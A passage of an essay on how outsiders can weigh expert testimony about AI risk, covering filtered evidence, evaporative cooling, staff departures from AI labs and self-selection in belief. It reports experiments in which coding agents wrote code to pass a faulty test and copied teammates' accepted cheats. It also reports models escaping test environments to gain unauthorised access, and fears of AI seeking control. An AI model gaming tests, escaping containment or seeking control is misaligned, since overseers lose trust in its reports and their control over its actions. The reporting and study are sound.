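The safety camp can make the same mistake when it listens to sceptics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies the types of scepticism about AI risk, analyses their root causes and suggests ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. Some sceptics may well be in denial, but a reader who already has an explanation for every type of scepticism can dismiss a good objection as easily as a bad one.

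### What would still move Sempere

Sempere said he was not accusing anyone of hiding things. He thought that arguments about AI could be filtered collectively without any individual being dishonest, just as medieval scholars produced many proofs of God without a conspiracy. He accepted that people who gave high estimates believed them sincerely, though he felt no obligation to defer to them. But he insisted that "you can't just ignore your evidence being filtered".

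Another essay on Read the Sequences, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes the problem this creates. A clever arguer is trying to sell you a closed box that may contain a diamond. He must tell the truth but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. If you could examine the box yourself, you could add up all the signs, but you know only the ones he chooses to mention.

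An advocate's argument still has some value as evidence. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that for many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case. Suppose an advocate's best argument has an 80% chance of being strong if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. A strong argument then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to 67%. A weak one has a ratio of 20/60, or one-third, and lowers it from 50% to 25%, even though it is an argument for the claim. *Biased information as anti-information* reaches the same conclusion with a statistical model in which filtered evidence for a belief can rationally push someone away from it.

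This helps explain why Sempere said that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, while weak or fuzzy arguments would do so much less. Advocates of a false claim can usually find a fuzzy argument for it, but not a valid proof. Sempere also planned to try the latest AI models himself, see which ways of thinking best predicted AI progress, and defer to a few people he trusted for independent reasons.

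Bensinger said all of this seemed right to him, but he and Sempere still disagreed about how good the existing arguments were. Sempere thought a 70% or 80% chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect". Bensinger took this to mean that almost certainly nobody had the evidence to justify such a figure, and he considered that claim overconfident. But he didn't expect people without his evidence to share his estimate, so even by his account an outsider need not adopt MIRI's numbers.

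### An outsider who cannot judge the arguments

Advice to weigh the arguments is of little use to people who can't follow them. Goldman's five kinds of evidence were meant to let such novices assess the experts instead, but Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices would need expertise to do this well. If they trust whoever answers objections most smoothly, they will often choose a practised debater over a genuine expert. To judge whether the experts' agreement is independent enough, they must know how much people in that field should rely on each other. Biologists, for example, reasonably accept the theory of evolution partly on trust.

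Levy also notes that people who reject climate science regularly dismiss its consensus as groupthink. Self-selection is an equally convenient charge, because it applies to every field to some extent. An outsider who uses it against AI safety researchers should be able to explain why she doesn't use it against climate scientists. A good answer would mention the quality of the evidence, which she can't judge.

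Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. But the novice has to learn about that dependence from someone. Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's tests only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Near-universal agreement among specialists would be a simpler guide, and *Believing to belong* gives it great weight, but specialists do not agree about AI risk.

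This outsider can't avoid relying on testimony, so she still has to decide how much to discount it. A commenter on Sempere's essay, who worked at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, deferred "at a discount" to well-informed people with high estimates and ended up near 5%, but noticed that a fixed discount rewards those people for giving more extreme numbers. If outsiders halve every estimate, a researcher who believes 20% can get that figure across by saying 40%, while an honest colleague who says 20% will be taken to mean 10%. Another commenter replied that this incentive might exist but did not seem to be having any effect.

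### Experiments as a substitute for testimony

Some claims become easier to check with time. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can assess it now, but on the day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it was right. Experiments can similarly let outsiders check claims about how AI systems behave, and much sooner.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from each other. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a language model working on a programming problem with a few software tools. One of the tests for each problem was faulty, so a correct solution would always fail it. The agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code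 to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An outsider can learn from these figures without knowing whether Vaid is worried about AI or why he chose this line of work. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, sample size and analysis before running each one. He also recorded the range in which he expected each result to fall. Anyone who doubts the findings can run the same test on the same models and should get about the same numbers, whatever they believe about AI. Not every result pointed towards danger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5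 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents that Vaid counted followed the rules.

Readers still have to take some things on trust. Vaid stored the plans in his own project's repository and will release them with the published article, so until then readers have only his word that he wrote them first. Language models also made the final decision about which submissions were cheats, though they were not told which experimental condition each one came from.

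Selection can also affect which questions researchers ask. Someone who worries about misaligned AI is more likely to study how cheating spreads than how honesty spreads. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and ran about 80% of the agents on a single OpenAI model. Small design choices made a large difference. In the first teams he tested, a third of agents cheated before they had seen anyone else do so. He traced this apparently spontaneous cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

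Researchers with an interest in the outcome can produce a skewed literature even when they run real experiments. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If either safety organisations or AI companies fund most experiments on AI misbehaviour, an outsider should ask what the other side would have tested.

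People can also read the same results differently. A safety researcher may see evidence that bad behaviour spreads through groups of AI agents even when each agent is well behaved alone. An engineer may see a fault with a practical remedy, since in one experiment 61 of 80 agents cheated when no honest teammate warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Vaid suggests that the agents may have treated the accepted cheat as permission, or may simply have copied the only code they had seen pass. He also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. An outsider who read only one of the two papers could therefore get the wrong idea about which company's models are more honest.

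## Whether departures make each camp more extreme

Outsiders rely on testimony for the questions about AI that experiments can't answer. If the average risk estimate among an organisation's staff rises from 50% to 70% in a year, the staff may have learned something alarming, or the least worried among them may have quit. Only the first would be a reason for an outsider to raise her own estimate.

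### How a group can shift when nobody changes their mind

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) tries to explain why some cults seem to come back stronger after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation was that individual members become more fanatical because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done. Someone who has given away all her property because flying saucers are coming can hardly bear to admit she was wrong, so she finds reasons to believe even more firmly.

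Yudkowsky's alternative explanation doesn't require any member to change. Physicists can cool a gas by trapping its atoms behind an energy barrier that only the fastest can cross. Those atoms take more than the average amount of energy with them, so the remaining gas is colder. Similarly, a cult's sceptical members are the most likely to leave when the saucers don't arrive, which makes the remaining group more extreme on average. The group also loses the restraint that the sceptics had placed on everyone else.

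Suppose five members of a safety organisation put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which averages 50%. The two with the lowest estimates leave, and the average of the other three is 70%. They then join two model builders who put the risk at 0% and 5%, and that group's average rises from 2.5% to 11.25%. Nobody has changed their mind, and the average of all seven people is still about 36%, but a journalist who surveyed both groups before and after could report that alarm was growing in both camps.

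Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. In the example, the move makes the safety organisation more extreme but the builders more moderate. Both camps can become more extreme at once if moderates leave both for other work. They can also do so by exchanging members, for instance if the safety researcher at 10% changes places with a builder at 40%.

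One departure can also lead to another. Once the members at 10% and 30% have gone, the one at 50% becomes the outlier, and if she leaves too, the average rises to 80%. Yudkowsky therefore advised groups to wait until well after an expulsion seems justified before carrying it out. He had seen a few social democrats on a mailing list insult its libertarians until most of the libertarians left. Most of those who remained stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. An outsider reading the list would see nothing from either the silent members or those who had left.

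Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, he also saw a benefit in closing ranks, because a science makes real progress only when its members can take a shared body of technical knowledge for granted and stop explaining themselves to outsiders. Safety researchers who no longer have to argue every day about whether the risk exists may get more done, but outsiders will learn less from their agreement.

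### Departure and persuasion together

*Conspiracy Theories* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2009) credits the mechanism to the political scientist Russell Hardin, whose chapter *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (2002) came out five years before Yudkowsky's essay named it. Someone has a crippled epistemology if she knows very few relevant things and much of what she knows is wrong, though she may be reasoning sensibly from what the people around her have told her. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that self-selection into and out of a group can produce this condition, because the people who might have corrected the others have left.

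In their version, discussion first pushes the group's typical opinion in one direction. Doubters and half-believers then leave, and the strongest believers stay. The group may shrink, but it may also attract recruits who are more committed than the people they replace.

Like-minded people who talk to each other usually end up with a more extreme version of the view they began with. Psychologists call this initial shift group polarisation. Sunstein (2019), in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, reports that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries have found it. People in such groups hear more arguments for their view than against it, gain confidence when others agree, and want their colleagues to think well of them. Someone whose confidence in a claim is seven out of ten may go up to nine when she finds that most of the group accepts it.

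Polarisation, unlike evaporative cooling, changes individuals' views, but departures can strengthen it. After the two least worried members leave the safety organisation, the other three hear fewer doubts. If this moves the member at 50% up to 60%, the average becomes 73.3%. Of the 23.3-point rise, 20 points come from the departures and 3.3 from persuasion.

Members who stay may also keep useful doubts to themselves. Sunstein describes an experiment in which groups of three chose between candidates for a marketing job. One candidate was clearly the best, but each member saw only part of the information. Almost no group chose correctly, because members mostly shared good news about the front-runner and bad news about the others. A safety researcher who knows of a weak point in the argument that AI is dangerous, or an engineer who has seen a model misbehave, might hold back in the same way.

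An organisation may also push doubters out. Carvalho and Sacks (2023), in *Radicalisation*, analyse movements in which the organisation screens out moderates and recruits only radicals, and treat this as the warning sign that a movement is becoming radical. Their paper is theoretical, but it suggests that outsiders who hear of several resignations should ask whether managers made the doubters unwelcome.

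### The cult that fell apart

The idea that failed predictions strengthen a group comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. With several paid observers, they joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand. According to the book, the group made little effort to find converts before the prophecy failed, but afterward it kept its faith and started recruiting.

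Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, disputes nearly all of this. Kelly, an independent scholar (not the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who wrote about peer disagreement), used newly unsealed archives that include the researchers' own notes. According to the notes, members recruited eagerly before the predicted date, and in one long session they tried to convince five boys that they were among the elect. Within months of the prophecy's failure, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically. The group dissolved, and Martin never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

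The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he encouraged this. On the night the prophecy failed, he criticised Martin's first explanation, left the house, and came back declaring that his doubts had gone. She wrote the message that made the group famous only after he returned. It said that the group's goodness had caused God to call off the flood.

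Kelly's case is strong because much of it comes from the researchers' own papers. But he grants that members kept up the new story for several days. Martin and her two most important followers also went on believing in messages from outer space, and Kelly found no record that the two followers ever formally recanted the prophecy.

Later studies of other groups mostly support him, at least on recruitment. A group of Pentecostals studied in the early 1960s kept their faith after the apocalypse they expected failed to arrive, but they did not try to win converts. A failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates hurt recruitment. Scholars of new religions have nonetheless tended to conclude that groups usually survive. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, attributes this conclusion partly to survivorship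 bias, since surviving cults are easier to study than vanished ones. He finds that groups most often end after a failed prophecy.

Evaporative cooling doesn't depend on *When Prophecy Fails*, because the arithmetic of the five members holds whatever happened in Martin's house. But if groups rarely grow stronger after a failed prophecy, there is less for the theory to explain. A group also becomes more extreme only if it loses its doubters and keeps enough committed members to carry on. In Martin's group, the doubters left early, but the believers soon left too. Cognitive dissonance also loses its most vivid example, although psychologists have tested it in many laboratory experiments that Kelly's archival work doesn't address.

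The episode also shows how a narrator can make a group look unanimous without any doubters leaving it. The book described 33 people who came to meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, of whom eight were heavily committed, seven were somewhat doubtful and 18 could hardly be called members. A year later, Festinger wrote of 25 to 30 followers who believed completely, and left out the doubters.

### Who quits ordinary organisations

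AI companies have more in common with other employers than with cults. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that staff become alike through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that suit them, employers hire applicants who seem to fit, and employees who don't fit leave. Schneider thought this process explained why organisations differ from one another, and that an organisation whose staff were too similar could become unable to adapt.

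Schneider and three colleagues tested part of the idea in 1998 with personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled each other more than chance would predict. This fits the model, but data on current managers alone can't separate the effect of people leaving from the effects of who applied and who was hired.

Studies that follow people over time are more useful. A 1991 study by Susan Jackson and colleagues followed the top management teams of 93 bank holding companies for four years. Teams whose members differed more in age, education and experience had higher turnover, and executives who were unlike their colleagues were more likely to leave. But in 2005 Amy Kristof-Brown and two colleagues pooled many studies and found that employees' fit with their organisation had a correlation of about −0.35 with wanting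 to quit and only about −0.14 with actually quitting, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in who leaves. Many people who feel out of place evidently stay, perhaps because they need the salary or like the city.

These studies measured personality, background and general fit, not whether employees thought their employer's product might kill everyone. Such a belief could be a much stronger reason to resign than a mismatch of temperament. Even so, they give an outsider a reason to expect ordinary turnover to change a group slowly, and a simple formula shows how slowly:

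change in the average = share who leave × (stayers' average − leavers' average)

In the five-person group, 40% left. The stayers averaged 70% and the leavers 20%, so the group's average rose by 0.4 × 50, or 20 points. If a tenth of a company's staff leave in a year, and they are on average five points more worried than those who stay, the company's average falls by only half a point.

### Departures from AI organisations

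The worried employees who left OpenAI to found Anthropic continued to build AI at their new company. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. He later said the group was convinced that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them safe would take more than scale. He also thought it was more productive to pursue his own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's.

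OpenAI still had worried researchers after the departures. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, joined from DeepMind in January 2021, just as the others were leaving. In 2023 the company set up a team under Leike and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The departures may have lowered average concern at OpenAI for a time, but they had little direct effect on the average across the capabilities camp, because Anthropic went on to build some of the most capable models.

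The 2024 departures from OpenAI fit evaporative cooling better. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May, and OpenAI broke up their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He put valuable equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. In August he estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people there working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had left.

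The researchers who left did not all give the same reason. When Sutskever left OpenAI, he said publicly that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AI, and he then started a rival company devoted to safe superintelligence. An outsider who treats every safety researcher's departure as a protest will overstate how much of the turnover came from fear.

Some worried people stayed. That June, four current OpenAI employees anonymously signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers. Concern had been common in the industry before the resignations. In March, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quoted a co-author of a report commissioned by the US government, who said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

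How much such departures matter depends on which group an outsider asks about. Suppose 14 people leave a company of 1,400, and they were 50 points more worried than the staff who remain. The company's average level of worry falls by half a point, which no survey would detect. If the same 14 people all leave a safety team of 30, and they were 10 points more worried than the 16 who stay, the team's average falls by almost five points. The 2024 departures could therefore have changed what OpenAI's safety researchers told outsiders while hardly affecting opinion across the company.

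Movement in the opposite direction is rarer. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and whose work safety researchers often use. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces and tests for training AI systems and eventually aims to automate all work. They stressed the enormous wealth that automation could create, and Barnett has argued that faster progress would benefit people alive today. Some people in the safety camp were angry that researchers from an institute they had regarded as an ally were trying to speed AI up.

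Barnett and Erdil had argued against some of the more alarming forecasts about AI before they left Epoch AI. Their departure may therefore have made the remaining staff more worried on average, as evaporative cooling predicts. But Epoch AI had other staff with varied views and kept publishing data about AI progress. This case is also a poor test of the safety camp, because Epoch AI mainly measures AI progress rather than trying to reduce its risks.

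People have continued to leave. In a single week of February 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced he was leaving, in part to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Jacob Coxon followed in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI in his resignation posts of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). His departure changed the average view at Anthropic little, if at all, but his posts reached far more people than anything he could have said to colleagues. Losing a worried employee may therefore spread concern outside these companies more than it reduces concern within them.

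### The worried people who stayed

Mills's November 2026 reporting suggests that the companies building the most capable models have not become calmer, although they should if their most frightened employees keep leaving. Her sources at Anthropic and OpenAI described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and a debate over whether to keep future models inside the companies permanently. One researcher told her that models smarter than people could trick them, and that many of today's safety methods would then stop working. Insiders disagreed about whether the problem was fixable.

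The companies' replies did little to contradict this. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". Both replies came from spokespeople, whose job is to protect the company, so they are better evidence that the concern is respectable at these companies than that anyone there will act on it.

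The report of widespread concern is compatible with a good deal of evaporative cooling. Suppose a company of 5,000 has 1,000 worried employees and 200 of them resign. The worried share falls from 20% to 16.7%, but a reporter could still easily find two dozen of the 800 who remain.

Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how people can supervise very capable AI, gave more specific evidence when he responded to Coxon's resignation. Axios quoted him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If working at an AI company drove out worried people, those who had stayed longest should generally be the calmest. But senior staff might be more concerned for reasons unrelated to who leaves. They may see the strongest models first. Anthropic's founders were also worried from the start, whereas someone hired in 2026 may have joined because it was a good job at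 one of the most valuable companies in the world. Hiring could therefore lower the average level of concern among junior staff even if no worried person ever left.

But several other employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Marks may be right about senior researchers but wrong about executives. Or executives may sound calmer at work than they feel, as Coxon thought they did in the press. An outsider can't tell which is true without a survey.

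Worried people also have reasons to stay. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Someone who accepts that reasoning has no need to resign when she becomes more frightened, and may even feel more needed. Evaporative cooling works only if people with unusual opinions are more likely to leave, and believing that staying prevents something worse makes worried people less likely to do so.

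Unvested shares can also delay departures, because staff who leave early forfeit them. Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety only after years at work, and presumably after their shares had vested. A company that pays in shares may therefore keep frightened staff for longer, then lose several at once when their shares vest.

### Telling departure from persuasion

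Axios reporters said in September 2026 that they had talked for months to dozens of people inside the companies and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". The best-known people to leave these companies were worried, so departures alone are unlikely to explain a rise in concern among those still inside. New employees may have arrived more worried than the old ones, existing staff may have frightened each other, or everyone may have reacted to the same events.

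That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. If these incidents made staff more worried, their testimony reflects new evidence about AI, but it reflects much less if their worry grew from spending all day with worried colleagues.

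To separate these causes, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question at least twice, and keep asking those who leave. The change in a group's average then has three parts:

change = (stayers' new average − stayers' old average) + *q* × (stayers' old average − leavers' old average) + *r* × (joiners' average − stayers' new average)

Here *q* is the share of the original group who left, and *r* is the share of the new group who just joined. In the five-person example, the departures raised the average by 20 points, and the stayers moved from 70% to 73.3%. If a recruit at 95% then joins, she makes up a quarter of the new group and raises the average by 5.4 points. The average is now 78.75%, up from 50%, but only 3.3 points of the rise came from people changing their minds.

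To find out why the stayers' views shifted, researchers would need to measure the shift and compare it with any shift among well-informed people who work elsewhere and have seen the same public evidence.

| What happened | Stayers' own estimates | Leavers' earlier estimates | Informed people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubters left | Unchanged | Lower than the stayers' | Unchanged |
| Colleagues persuaded each other | Moved towards the group's view | Similar to the stayers' | Unchanged |
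| Public evidence of danger appeared | Rose | Similar to the stayers' | Rose as well |
| Staff saw private evidence of danger | Rose | Similar to the stayers' | Unchanged until the evidence came out |

The table assumes a group in which worry is the prevailing view and only one thing happens at a time. Private evidence is the hardest to identify. Employees who have used an unreleased model may know something that outsiders don't, but outsiders can't easily tell their alarm from alarm that colleagues have picked up from each other. If estimates jump soon after staff gain access to a new model, among those who used it but not among colleagues in the same office who didn't, the model is the more likely cause.

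A survey of this kind would have to keep answers confidential, because an employee won't give her honest estimate if her manager can read it. Researchers would still need to link her answers from one year to the next, so an independent organisation could hold the names and publish only the averages for stayers, leavers and joiners. It should record estimates before anyone resigns, because someone who has just quit over safety may remember having been more worried than she was. It should also ask why people left, since departures unrelated to people's views on AI, such as a move for a partner's job, don't make the group more extreme on average.

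No AI company or safety organisation is known to have published such figures. Until one does, outsiders can look at dated statements from people who stayed in the same job, and give less weight to claims that a group's mood has changed.

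## Whether belief comes before the career

A survey of researchers' current views doesn't show when they formed them. Suppose nine in ten safety researchers think AI is dangerous. If they already thought so when they applied for their jobs, their agreement mostly reflects who applied. Their agreement is better evidence if most of them arrived unsure and were convinced by years of study, because studying the question could have convinced them of the opposite.

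Even agreement that comes from study can mislead her, since people can learn a mistake as thoroughly as a truth.

### Opposite lessons at Oxford and Harvard

G. A. Cohen's lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction* describes his choice between two universities, an example Thomas Kelly used to show that the number of people who hold a view can mean little. In 1961 Cohen could do his graduate work in philosophy at Harvard or at Oxford. One of his teachers in Montreal told him that Harvard's W. V. O. Quine was a far better philosopher than Oxford's A. J. Ayer. Cohen had no opinion about that, and chose Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts.

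At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask whether any claim was analytic or synthetic, and to challenge visitors who couldn't answer. In his second year he read Quine's argument that no such distinction exists. He didn't want Quine to be right, but he tried not to let that sway him, studied the arguments closely and decided they were bad. Most people of his generation who studied at Harvard came to reject the distinction. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him, because where he studied has no bearing on who is right.

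Self-selection can't explain Cohen's belief, because he knew little about Oxford philosophy when he chose Oxford, and he formed the belief after careful study. So even if a safety researcher says she had no view until she read the literature, an outsider should ask who chose what she read, and whether people who read the same things elsewhere reached the same conclusion.

Cohen considered the reply that Oxford had shown him a deeper case for the distinction than outsiders heard, but rejected it because Harvard had presumably shown its students an equally deep case against. Similarly, safety researchers and engineers can both be right when they complain that the other side has met only the shallow version of their view.

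Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected your belief but doesn't bear on whether it is true, such as Cohen's choice of university. Nearly every belief has such an influence behind it, so Vavova denies that finding one is always a reason for doubt. She holds that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken. As with Christensen's Independence principle, that reason can't rest on the belief or the arguments for it.

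She illustrates the rule with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards that reading of the data. They won't tell you which half you were in. You have to become less confident, and you can't avoid this by replying that pet therapy does work, so you must have read the data correctly.

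Cohen was in much the same position. He thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers. They taught opposite answers, so at least one was misleading its students, but he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova adds that he could have had such a reason, for example if Quine had been so charismatic that students believed whatever he told them, while Ayer was a bore.

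Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that such influences are less worrying if people can rationally respond to the same evidence in more than one way. This might reassure a believer in either AI camp, but it does little for an outsider, who still needs to know which camp is right even if both are reasonable.

An engineer who took a job for the pay and came to share her colleagues' calm about AI is in Cohen's position, and so is a student who joined a safety group for the companionship and came to share its worry. People who held their view before they joined aren't exempt, because the irrelevant influence may have come earlier, from a parent's politics or a book they read at 17.

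### Philosophers who believe in God

Philosophers of religion have studied their own field's self-selection more closely than AI researchers have studied theirs. Kraay (2013), in *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion*, gives figures from a survey of philosophers with doctorates. Of the 101 who specialised in philosophy of religion, 70 accepted or leaned towards theism. Of all 1,803 respondents, 295 did. The rate was therefore 69% among specialists and 13% among the other respondents.

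The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) offered two possible explanations for such a gap. People who already believed in God for other reasons may have gone into philosophy of religion in large numbers, or the philosophers who have studied the arguments for God in depth, and so understand them best, may find them convincing. Safety researchers' agreement about AI could be explained in the same two ways.

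De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, tried to find out by asking the specialists. She advertised an anonymous questionnaire on a philosophy mailing list and philosophy blogs, so the respondents selected themselves, and she analysed 139 replies. The questions, most of them open, covered what had led people to specialise, what they believed, and whether their religious beliefs had changed. Two graduate students categorised the answers without seeing the respondents' age, gender or country.

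Of the 139 respondents, 85 (61.1%) were theists, 80 of them Christians. Religious identity or experience was the most common reason for specialising, at 36%, followed by philosophical interest at 33% and education at 20%. Only 7% mentioned wanting to defend or spread their religion. De Cruz warns that such answers probably understate irrelevant influences, because people don't notice everything that shapes their views and philosophers like to think of themselves as guided by argument.

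The replies suggest that belief usually came first. If these 139 people had started out with the same share of theists as other philosophers, about 13%, 18 of them would have been theists, and at least 67 more would have had to convert to reach 85. Only 13 reported moving from atheism or agnosticism to religious belief. Persuasion can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between specialists and other philosophers, unless a great many respondents misremembered their past beliefs.

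It is much harder to tell which way study pushes people. In De Cruz's sample, 17 people (12.2%) had gone from belief to nonbelief and 13 (9.4%) had gone the other way. Among the atheists and agnostics, 12 of 33 had once been believers, which De Cruz reports as 33% but is actually 36%. Among the theists, 11 of 85 (12.9%) had once been atheists or agnostics. Someone comparing the shares for these two groups might conclude that studying philosophy of religion mostly makes people lose their faith.

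But almost equal numbers had crossed in each direction, twelve one way and eleven the other. The twelve make up a larger share of the group they joined mainly because that group is smaller, with 33 people rather than 85. To measure the effect of study, we need to divide each number by the size of the group those people started in, which we can work out from De Cruz's counts.

| Starting point | People | Changed sides | Share who changed |
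|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 86 | 12 | 14% |
| Atheists and agnostics | 32 | 11 | 34% |

Now the nonbelievers look easier to persuade. At these rates, a class split evenly between believers and nonbelievers would end up about 60% believers.

That conclusion is no more reliable than the first one, because the survey reached only people still in the field. Someone who took up the subject to understand her faith has less reason to continue once she has lost it, and Kraay mentions one fairly high-profile "defection" from the field. Nobody knows how many believers lost their faith and moved to other work, but if another 27 had, the two rates would be equal at 34%, and any more would reverse the result.

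People can also change their minds before they choose a specialism, and many of De Cruz's respondents who lost their faith did so as undergraduates. A student who becomes religious at 19 gains a reason to take up philosophy of religion, while one who stops believing may go into logic instead. The survey would then include more people who gained faith than people who lost it, even if equal numbers of students changed in each direction. But one professor who lost her faith during an introductory philosophy course, and felt that her life had lost its meaning, has worked on philosophy of religion ever since, partly to understand what happened to her.

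If belief comes first, years of study may also do less to correct it. Kraay describes a paper in which Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols accuse philosophers of religion of widespread bias. They cite research which found that clever, sophisticated people with firm prior views on a question are the most prone to favour evidence for what they already think. Kraay finds their evidence about actual philosophers thin, since they give few examples. De Cruz's results are also mildly reassuring, because only 18% of her respondents said their beliefs had changed little or not at all. But many of the others had become more sophisticated or less dogmatic without changing sides.

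De Cruz doesn't think that self-selection alone should make a specialist doubt his views. A Christian who realises that he chose the subject because of his upbringing hasn't learned that he reasons badly, so Vavova's rule doesn't require him to revise his views. De Cruz is more troubled by the options that he and his colleagues never considered. Someone who carefully picks one of three answers to a puzzle should lose confidence when she finds that pages are missing from her book and that there were really 30 possible answers. Both AI camps could likewise have overlooked alternatives to anything that nearly all their members took for granted before they started, such as that machines can become as intelligent as people.

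Her conclusion is about what specialists should believe, so it gives outsiders no reason to rely on the specialists' numbers.

### Builders who became worried

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped develop the methods behind today's AI, and both became publicly alarmed about it in 2023. Their testimony is useful partly because of their age. Bengio began his research in 1986, when very few people were debating whether AI could wipe out humanity, so a view on that question can hardly have influenced his choice of field. Someone who joins an AI company now has almost certainly heard the debate.

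Hinton's departure from Google, at 75, became public on 1 May 2023, when Prakash (2023) reported it in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind. He had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain. He now saw that models with far fewer connections than a brain held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any person, and that anything one copy learned could be shared with all the others at once. He feared that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon work out that gaining control helps with almost any other goal. "I have suddenly switched my views", Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying. He also said that Google had done nothing wrong, so resentment of his employer is a poor explanation.

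Bengio described his own change in more detail that August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023). He recalls reading an advance copy of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument and thought it good that somebody was working on the problem. But he believed human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he carried on with his research.

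When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed. GPT-4, released the following March, was visibly better at reasoning, probably with no fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed a public letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

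The order of events affects what Bengio's testimony is evidence for. He had known the main argument for danger for about four years before it frightened him, and in between he changed his view of how soon it would matter. Hinton's reasons were also largely about how capable AI had become. Their changes of mind are therefore good evidence that AI advanced faster than its own pioneers expected. They are weaker evidence that a superhuman AI would turn against people, and an outsider who already expects rapid progress has less to learn from them.

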